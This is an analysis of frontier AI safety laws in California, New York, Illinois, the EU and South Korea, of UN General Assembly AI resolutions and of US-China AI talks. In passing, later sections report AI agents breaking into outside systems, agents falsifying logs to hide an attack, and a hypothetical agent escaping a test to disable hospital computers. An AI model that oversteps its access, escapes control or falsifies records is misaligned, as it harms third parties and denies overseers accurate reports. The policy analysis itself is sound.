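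A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
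- evading the control of its developer or user

Information that people can already find in much the same form outside AI models does not count, and neither does lawful activity by the federal government.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the dangers of using a model inside the company. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against staff who work on these risks and warn the authorities.

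SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the law sets no minimum standard for the thresholds in those frameworks. This gives developers an incentive to set thresholds very high or describe them vaguely, because promising to stop at a precise, low level of danger carries more legal risk.

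### The ban that New York removed

New York's legislature first passed a bill much closer to a red line. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, prohibited large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by either a weapon of mass destruction or a model committing serious crimes without meaningful human intervention. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could ask a court for an injunction, which might have blocked a release.

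The legislators did not define "unreasonable", so this was not a fixed limit. It would still have moved the final decision about whether a risk was acceptable from companies to the courts.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* similarly complained that the attorney general would have "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable.

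Hochul signed the amended act on 27 March 2026. Legislators had removed the ban and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms. Cooley also lists an annual independent audit among the duties they dropped, but an earlier amendment had already removed that duty before the bill passed in 2025, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

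The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties largely match California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report most incidents. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the act no longer provides for injunctions. New York goes further than California by letting an office in its Department of Financial Services write detailed rules. The office may add reporting requirements, but the act does not explicitly allow it to set an acceptable level of risk.

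### The audit in Illinois

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. It was the third state to impose such duties on large developers, and it went further by requiring annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same triggers and definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not need a framework or an auditor until a year later. Fines match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

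The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and employ or contract experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

These are strong protections, but the audit only checks whether a company followed its own framework. An auditor should notice if the company skipped a required test, but the company could still pass if its framework allowed it to accept a high risk of an epidemic.

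### The EU's code and South Korea's act

In the EU, the duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models are binding, but the code that explains how to meet them is optional. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers models that pose "systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the EU sets no minimum revenue.

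The AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, to cover large-scale effects of a model's most advanced capabilities on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Zhang and colleagues explain that the Code gives special attention to weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers that sign the Code define tiers of risk based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. They also estimate when they might build a model beyond the highest tier, so that the authorities can prepare.

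The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by demanding access to a model or recalling it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Signatories still set their own "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and use them to decide whether to proceed, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They also commit to safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

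South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a weaker version of the same idea. Companies whose systems exceed a training threshold set by decree must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and report the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Schwab and colleagues concluded that no jurisdiction in their study outside the EU clearly obliges developers to evaluate their models, so the Korean duty is at best a borderline case of such an obligation.

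| Law | Training trigger | Maximum fine | Main duties start | Who judges the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs | $10 million, then $30 million | Replaced by the final version | The developer, then possibly a court |
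| New York RAISE Act, final | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2028 | The developer, with a yearly audit of compliance |
| EU AI Act and Code | 10²⁵ operations | 3% of turnover or €15 million | August 2025 | The developer, but the Commission can intervene |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Set by decree | 30 million won | January 2026 | The developer, which reports to a ministry |

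### One model under each law

Suppose that in 2028, when all of these duties apply, an American company with annual revenue of $10 billion finishes training a model using well over 10²⁶ operations. With its refusals switched off, the model gives a novice serious help towards making a biological weapon, including unpublished steps. The company adds filters that block most such requests, but expert testers sometimes get past them. The company wants to release the model in America, Europe and South Korea.

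In California, whether a company may lawfully release a model whose filters experts can beat depends on the company's own framework. If the framework forbids the release, releasing the model breaks the law, and the maximum penalty would be 0.01% of the company's annual revenue. If the framework only requires the company's leaders to find that the risk is "sufficiently" low, they can make that finding and lawfully release the model. Either way, the company must publish summaries of what it assessed and found, although it may redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets. It may not make materially misleading statements about the danger.

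The company could also rewrite the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Read literally, SB 53 would let it loosen the rule, release the model the next day and explain the change later, though a court might hold the company to the version still on its website.

New York's final act would lead to much the same result, with a higher fine for repeat violations. Under the version first passed, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release. The judge would have had to decide whether the remaining risk was unreasonable, and might have allowed the release if the filters worked well enough. Even the deleted ban was more flexible than a strict red line.

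Illinois would also let the company release the model without anyone's approval. Later, possibly many months after the model went on sale, an auditor would review the relevant documents and report whether the company had followed its framework.

If the company had signed the EU Code, it could not proceed after finding the risk unacceptable, but it would judge the risk by its own criteria and could proceed if they allowed for filters that occasionally fail. The Commission could disagree, examine the model, order the company to withdraw it and impose a fine, which at 3% of turnover would be $300 million. The Commission would probably act only after the release, because the company needs no prior approval. In South Korea, the company would have to reduce the risk and report the results, but no particular level of danger would automatically bar the model.

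A strict international red line would forbid the release in every country that accepted it until the company could show that the model would not give anyone this help.

### The case for these laws

Like the EU's bans on particular uses, these laws bind companies without waiting for the United States and China to agree. Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois senator behind SB 315, called for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" when she welcomed the law, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. SB 53 will have been in force for a year by the Global Call's deadline.

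The laws also address a weakness seen in developers' voluntary policies since 2024. A company can still weaken its framework when a rival catches up, but a large developer in California must now publish its reasons and may not mislead the public about whether it follows the framework, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The state laws cover models that a company uses only internally, which matters because some of the most worrying incidents have happened before release.

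A third argument is that similar laws could grow into a common standard. DLA Piper (2026) calls the state laws "an emerging de facto national standard" for how developers report on their most advanced models. Zhang and colleagues find California's scale of harm consistent with the most severe level in China's plan for natural disasters. If more countries adopted the same definitions, diplomats would have less to negotiate.

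The laws have so far converged mostly on procedure. California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in the same words, and all three let each developer choose its own thresholds. The EU defines the harms differently. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, who found that neither "catastrophic risk" nor "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53 had a direct counterpart in EU law. Governments could copy these laws for years without agreeing on how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

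### The gaps

Enforcement in California depends heavily on information from the companies, and the state does not require audits. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that officials would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois will address part of this objection, but not until 2028.

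Incident reports may not fill the gap either. Under SB 53, a developer has to report a loss of control that causes death or injury. If a model broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it, unless the model had also deceived the developer to get round controls in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Gomez and colleagues also found no duty to report near misses.

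The triggers leave out some developers. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada fall below California's computing threshold, according to the estimates Schwab and colleagues used. The first version of New York's law covered some smaller models made by distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a larger one, but the final version does not. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller models could become dangerous, and the state's technology department must recommend any changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

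Foreign developers are harder to regulate. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. SB 53 does not state a territorial limit, but Cooley notes that California courts generally presume state laws do not apply outside the state. A developer that trains its model abroad and stays out of these markets can largely ignore these laws.

Governments also escape most of these duties. In New York's and Illinois's laws, the definition of a "person" who can be a developer covers companies and other nongovernmental organisations, so a government laboratory that trained its own model would fall outside it. An international ban could bind governments' own laboratories. This gap is probably the hardest for national laws to close, since few governments are likely to bar their own military from building something its rivals may already have.

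### Whether Washington will override the states

State laws could also disappear, because the US Constitution lets Congress override, or pre-empt, them with a federal law. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws could not do this alone. Zhang and colleagues write that such laws generally survive unless Congress acts. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to act, according to Cooley, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act would remain in force unless Congress or the courts decided otherwise. Illinois still passed its law four months later. Congress does not appear to have passed a pre-emption law by early December 2026.

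The effect of pre-emption would depend on what Congress replaced the state laws with. If it passed no replacement, American developers would go back to voluntary promises, apart from their duties in Europe and elsewhere. If it adopted California's SB 53 nationally, Illinois would probably lose its audits. Congress could also set stricter rules than any state has, including a ban like the one New York dropped.

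The states differ in how much of their laws they would let federal rules replace. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following equivalent federal rules. Illinois can accept federal rules in place of its whole act, but only if they require independent audits at least as strict as its own. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer.

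### The first broken threshold

A lawsuit over a breached threshold would test these laws better than further comparison of their texts. An attorney general would have to show that a developer released a model, or used it internally, in a way that its own framework prohibited. If the developer had promised only to reduce risks "sufficiently", the court would have to decide whether such a promise can be broken. If it ruled that it can, judges could begin to define what vague frameworks require. If the state lost because the wording was too loose, legislators would have good reason to write minimum thresholds into the law. California has already sued OpenAI, but that case would provide this test only if the state relied on SB 53 and on OpenAI's own framework.

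The EU could provide a different test if the Commission withdrew a model whose developer had judged the risk acceptable. That would establish that a public authority, and not only the company, can decide where the limit lies. If the developer then changed the model everywhere, the EU's limit would work somewhat like an international one. If it sold the original version outside Europe, people elsewhere would still face the risk, and so would Europeans if someone used the model to start an epidemic.

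## Can the United Nations set limits? The General Assembly texts of 2024 to 2026

A limit agreed by the 193 members of the UN General Assembly would have the backing of many countries that Californian and European laws don't reach. Between March 2024 and August 2025, the Assembly adopted four main texts on civilian AI, each without a vote. In the first, member states called on one another to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. But none of the four prohibits a specific use or behaviour of AI, and by November 2026 members were divided even over a draft about the UN's own AI panel.

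### How the Assembly writes a resolution

The General Assembly's resolutions on AI are only recommendations, but the Assembly can use them to set up UN bodies, open treaty negotiations or ask for a prohibition. In 2005, for example, it called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity. That declaration passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain voted against it and continued to allow scientists to clone embryos for medical research.

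The verbs in a resolution show how much the members are asking for. "Encourages" leaves almost everything to each state. "Calls upon" is a firmer request, and "demands" is firmer still, though no more binding. "Decides" usually introduces something the Assembly can do itself, such as setting up a panel.

Normally a sponsor circulates a draft and diplomats negotiate it in informal meetings. If no state then asks for a vote, the Assembly's president declares the text adopted. Because any state can ask for a vote, a sponsor that wants to claim the whole world's support has good reason to drop or soften words that even one delegation finds unacceptable. Diplomats also reuse "agreed language", wording that members have accepted before. Most of the bargaining takes place in the informal meetings, so official records rarely show who asked for a word to be removed.

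One such compromise appears in both 2024 AI resolutions, which promote the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". The phrase gives developing countries a mention of technology transfer while assuring richer countries that nobody will force their companies to share technology. Red lines are harder to compromise on in this way, because a ban on AI systems copying themselves "except where appropriate" would prohibit very little.

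The Assembly also divides its work by subject. Its First Committee deals with disarmament and international security, and its Second Committee with economics and development. The two resolutions of 2024 went straight to the full Assembly, but under an agenda item on following up UN development conferences. An AI model that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon does not clearly belong to either area, because the model is a civilian product and the weapon is a disarmament matter. Diplomats working in each area can therefore reasonably treat the problem as the other's responsibility.

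The General Assembly has used stronger language in its disarmament texts. In December 2025 it voted 118 to 9 on a text that "demanded" human control over nuclear command systems, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

### The four texts

| Text | Who proposed it | Adoption | Scope | Nearest thing to a red line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
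| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | United States | Without a vote | Non-military AI | A call to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | China | Without a vote | Help for countries building up non-military AI | A statement that states must respect human rights |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Negotiated by all members, with Sweden and Zambia leading the talks | Without a vote | Digital technology in general | A commitment to promote human oversight of AI |
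| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | President of the General Assembly | Without a vote | A panel and a dialogue on non-military AI | None |

The American resolution was the Assembly's first on AI. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Resolution on AI gets UN's full agreement*, the United States spent several months negotiating it with more than 120 countries, including Russia, China and Cuba. The draft already had 55 sponsors when it was circulated on 11 March as the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). Most of it is about using AI for development, but paragraph 5 contains the strongest sentence on limits in any of the four texts. It calls on all states and, "where applicable", others such as companies to "refrain from or cease the use" of any AI system that nobody could run without breaking international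 human rights law, or that creates "undue risks" for people's enjoyment of their rights.

Article 19, an organisation that defends free expression, strongly commended this wording. It is a prohibition in form, since it asks governments to stop using the systems altogether rather than add safeguards, but it would be hard to apply. Police could use a face-recognition system to track protesters, and an airport could use the same system to check the passports of travellers who consent. The system can therefore operate lawfully, so the first test does not rule it out. The second test might, but each government decides for itself which risks are "undue".

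The sentence also covers only the use of a system, so, much like the EU's bans, it leaves out models still in the laboratory. Elsewhere in the resolution, states encourage testing before deployment, incident reporting and human oversight, such as the review of automated decisions. That review would help someone wrongly refused benefits by a computer, but it would do little about a model that resists being switched off.

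China's resolution followed on 1 July 2024, with more than 140 co-sponsors according to China Daily (2024). The United States supported it. The resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), contains no call to refrain from anything. It reuses part of the American resolution's sentence on badly designed or malicious AI, but in a weaker form. In March, members had recognised that such systems "pose risks" and had listed those risks, from discrimination to accidents. In July, they recognised only that the systems "could pose potential risks and challenges", and listed none.

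The Chinese text also shows how governments can agree on words while disagreeing about what they mean. In paragraph 6, members call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The United States accepted this phrase while planning to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment. An equally vague red line would be just as easy to adopt, and each state could still believe that only others had crossed it.

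World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. On AI, they committed to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight, and to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue, but they did not say what AI must never do. In the chapter on the internet, however, they committed to refrain from internet shutdowns, which some of their governments had previously imposed. UN members can therefore agree by consensus to refrain from a specific act, at least when nobody will check whether they comply.

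Resolution 79/325 set up the planned panel and dialogue. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, and the President of the General Assembly submitted the draft. The panel's 40 experts review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and publish a report each year. Member states wanted the report to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the experts can describe a danger but are not meant to recommend a ban.

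The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. If every member state spoke for five minutes, the speeches would take about 16 hours. The schedule also includes a presentation of the panel's report and thematic discussions, which leaves little time to draft anything.

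### Why the texts contain no prohibition on frontier AI

The absence of red lines from these texts is usually blamed on the need for consensus, but this is only an inference. It is well documented that the sponsors valued consensus. Before the March 2024 resolution was adopted without a vote, the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, called the breadth of agreement perhaps its "most quietly radical aspect". Confirming that consensus removed a red line would require an earlier draft containing a ban on, say, self-replication, and evidence that the ban was dropped during negotiations. No state complained of losing such a ban in the statements made when resolution 79/325 was adopted, or when states later voted on the panel's members.

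It is at least as likely that no government proposed a limit. The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared in September 2025, after the Assembly had adopted all four texts. Scientists had asked for bans on dangerous AI behaviour in 2024, but governments first discussed thresholds in any detail at Seoul that May, two months after the American resolution. Diplomats in New York were mostly negotiating about development and may not have considered self-copying models their responsibility.

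The exclusion of military AI is the best-documented explanation, because it is written into both resolutions. Resolution 78/265 covers only systems "in the non-military domain", and 78/311 says it "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". This fully explains why neither resolution deals with autonomous weapons or nuclear launch decisions, but not why neither deals with civilian models that copy themselves, deceive their testers or help criminals, which they could have covered.

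Developing countries have also said publicly that access is a priority. Most of them belong to the Group of 77, a UN bloc of developing states that usually speaks jointly with China. According to the United Nations' summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq spoke for the group on resolution 79/325. It said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core priorities, which included help with building AI capacity and a meaningful part in decisions.

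However, wanting access does not mean opposing limits. In February 2026 Uruguay, speaking for the same group, recalled its "consistent call" for comprehensive international frameworks. The two aims could even support each other, since poorer countries would have fewer means to cope with an AI-assisted epidemic. That talk of access crowded out talk of limits is only an inference, plausible mainly because negotiators have limited time and the Group of 77 has a majority of the Assembly's votes.

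American and Chinese preferences explain some texts better than others. The Biden administration led the negotiations on the only resolution with a "refrain from or cease" sentence, so in March 2024 the United States was helping to write limits, even if vague ones. The evidence that the United States objects to UN work on AI comes from the Trump administration, but even that administration let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote. It could easily have objected, since at the same meeting it requested a vote on a text about the UN's cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against it. It presumably found the panel and the dialogue mild enough to tolerate.

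China has put capacity-building first throughout. Its own resolution was devoted to the subject, and in February 2026 its representative urged the panel to treat it as a "core issue". This emphasis does not mean that China rejected a specific limit on civilian AI in the Assembly, since no text had proposed one.

### The panel, the dialogue and a lost consensus

Agreement on the UN's AI bodies lasted less than six months. In February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Assembly's appointment of the 40 experts chosen by the Secretary-General. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She told the organisation to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of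 trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. The vote showed that the United States could not stop the Assembly from setting up a body that most members wanted. It also showed how broad the American objection had become, since it extended even to a panel with no power to regulate anyone.

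Britain's representative urged the panel's experts to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling differences of opinion. If the panel ever reports that a certain capability is too dangerous, governments that dislike the finding will look for faults in its methods.

The Assembly held a briefing on the panel's work in June 2026, and El Salvador and Estonia chaired the dialogue's first full session in Geneva the following month. Under resolution 79/325, the chairs summarise the discussion and do not negotiate a text, so the session was unlikely to produce a red line. In September, the panel issued a brief on loss of human control. This gave governments a scientific account of a danger that many campaigners want to ban, but governments still had to decide whether to ban anything.

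The Assembly could still agree on symbolic measures. On 31 August 2026, it adopted a resolution proposed by Tajikistan that makes 31 August the International Day of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence from 2027, as International Diplomat's *Adoption by the United Nations General Assembly of the Resolution* (2026) reports.

Members split much more evenly on 24 November, when the Second Committee voted on a Russian draft about supporting the panel and the dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with about two-fifths of the UN's members in favour. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, but Russian reports give 42. EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a trade resolution approved at the same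 meeting, so one of its figures may be a mistake.

The Russian draft did not advance efforts to set a red line. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a Russian state media account, describes a text that opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations, calls for wider access for developing countries and excludes military uses. The Russian newspaper Kommersant quotes a clause that says states must respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The clause closely follows the opening of paragraph 5 in the American resolution of 2024. The Russian accounts do not mention the next part of that paragraph, in which states called for an end to the use of systems incompatible with human rights.

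The opponents gave several reasons, and hardly any of them concerned the danger of AI:

- The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Britain said that the vote itself showed the lack of consensus.
- Ireland, for the European Union, complained that Russia was departing from an earlier commitment and trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussion had begun.
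- Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because no one had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next dialogue. This matters for red lines too, because a limit negotiated mostly by countries that can afford to attend would have a weaker claim to represent the world's views.

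The vote is a poor guide to which governments would accept a limit on frontier AI. Norway, Canada and Australia all signed the call for an institution to control frontier models that September, and all three criticized the Russian draft. China, Brazil, Egypt and India voted for the draft, and none was on the call's original list. Much of the support behind the 79 votes was for access to the technology and against Western control of it, so the total does not measure support for strict UN rules. The vote does show that the UN's AI work has become part of older quarrels, which will make it harder to pass any text without a vote.

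The full Assembly was due to take the final decision in December. It usually follows the committee. In 2024, it adopted all 39 resolutions that the Second Committee had recommended, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Second Committee Reports by Adopting 39 Resolutions*. If it follows the committee again, the result will be a majority resolution on how the UN discusses AI, with no list of things that AI must not do.

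### What would count as a UN limit

The clearest evidence that the United Nations can set limits would be a resolution that names a behaviour or use and calls on states to prohibit it. Members could start from paragraph 5 of the American resolution and replace its general test of "undue risks" with a specific one, for instance by calling on states to forbid anyone to develop or deploy an AI system that copies itself to other computers without human approval. Such a resolution would not be binding, but a legislature could turn that wording into law, which it could hardly do with "undue risks". If both the United States and China let the resolution pass, developers in both countries would find it harder to argue that no common standard exists.

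A majority could also adopt the same text over American objections. This would prove that the Assembly can write a limit, but compliance would be uncertain. Most frontier developers are American, and the states that voted for the limit would have to rely on their own laws and markets to enforce it, as they do now. The cloning declaration shows that a divided vote may change little in the countries that are outvoted.

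A decision to start treaty negotiations would be worth more than another declaration, and there is an encouraging precedent. In December 2019, the Assembly adopted a Russian-led resolution to begin work on a cybercrime treaty by 79 votes to 60, with the United States and the European Union opposed. They joined the negotiations anyway, and five years later the Assembly adopted the convention without a vote. The 2019 vote count was almost the same as the one in November 2026. But every government already punished some computer crime and wanted help catching offenders abroad. A treaty on frontier AI would restrain companies that the United States wants to help, and Russia did not propose one in its 2026 draft.

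The next scheduled opportunity to set limits is the dialogue's New York session in 2027. Its co-chairs are to consult governments and look for "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI, which would then feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. If governments included even one prohibited behaviour in those understandings, and the review turned it into a mandate for negotiations with a set date, the UN would have met the lower of the two tests that follow from the Global Call, though after the deadline. If the priorities mentioned "human oversight" again but did not specify what a system or its developer must not do, the Assembly would have made little progress since 2024.

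## Will the United States and China accept any shared limit?

The UN General Assembly cannot force American or Chinese developers to stop anything, but the US and Chinese governments could between them regulate most of the companies that build frontier models. Since 2024, the two governments have agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons, a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and, according to the US Treasury secretary, a rule about military decisions. The sentence on nuclear weapons is the only limit that both governments are known to have published.

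### One sentence about nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) uses the same wording in a list of "common understandings". This political commitment has no legal force or means of verification, and either government could abandon it without notice.

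The sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons. An AI system could still analyse radar data or recommend a response, as long as a person decides whether to launch. A president with a few minutes to judge an AI-generated warning would be in control in this sense, but might have little choice except to trust the software.

The agreement also required very little of either side. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. The Biden administration had forbidden its own agencies to do so a month earlier. Even so, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted reports that the Americans had to push a reluctant China to agree. A journalist reminded Sullivan that only weeks or months earlier, China had refused to sign a text with a similar rule from a summit in Seoul. China had evidently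 become willing to agree with Biden on a rule like the one it had rejected in a larger group.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The Lima statement did not immediately lead to further talks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they seemed uninterested. That changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed officials in both capitals. When Trump visited Beijing that May, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Their last official talks on the subject had taken place two years earlier, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

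Xi's visit to Washington in September produced an agreement to talk about AI, but neither government announced a limit on what AI may do. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for SI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's State Council published nearly the same words a day later, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows, but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but Chinese officials continued to write "AI".

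The two governments also presented the purpose of the talks differently. Before the summit, Trump claimed that China shared his wish to leave AI as it is, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi spoke of keeping AI's development under human control. China's foreign ministry later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI but maintained its preference for the UN, as Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports.

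According to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations, and the lead trade negotiators, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, set it up. They had already held a first session. This gives AI regular attention from senior officials, but also makes it easy for either side to suspend the AI talks during a tariff dispute or ask for chips in return for cooperation. In the 2024 Geneva talks, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, four participants told the Los Angeles Times.

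Bessent has since said that future sessions could cover more ambitious topics, such as AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, two of the campaigners' main concerns. In a November speech quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the session promised for November took place.

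### How a warning might work

Suppose an AI agent built by an American company escapes from a test and shuts down the computers at a Shanghai hospital. Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the US government. Washington could help the hospital and make retaliation less likely by quickly telling Beijing that it was an accident and how to stop the agent.

Before anyone could send that message, the company would have to notice the escape and tell its government, and officials would have to decide it was serious enough to report. Someone in Beijing with the right technical knowledge would then have to receive the warning and believe it. As of 17 November, the two governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

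They had not published a definition of an incident either. Bessent said in September that alerts would cover situations that threaten national security, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested several more specific triggers:

- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely one was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
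- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital.
- His colleague Melanie Sisson included deliberate attacks using AI as well as accidents, and said that anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

Governments might go years without exchanging a warning under Chan's definition, but they might exchange warnings quite often under Triolo's, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both broke into outside systems in 2026. Deliberate attacks are the hardest to include, because a government that ordered an attack is unlikely to report it.

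Triolo also said that both countries would first need rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents. Neither has a complete system. Triolo thinks a break-in that injures nobody is the kind of incident likely to trigger a warning, but California's law may not cover it. China's incident guidelines are only advisory. Even a strict reporting law would depend on the developer knowing what had happened, and OpenAI's agents tried to hide their attack on Hugging Face by falsifying logs.

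### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he added that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

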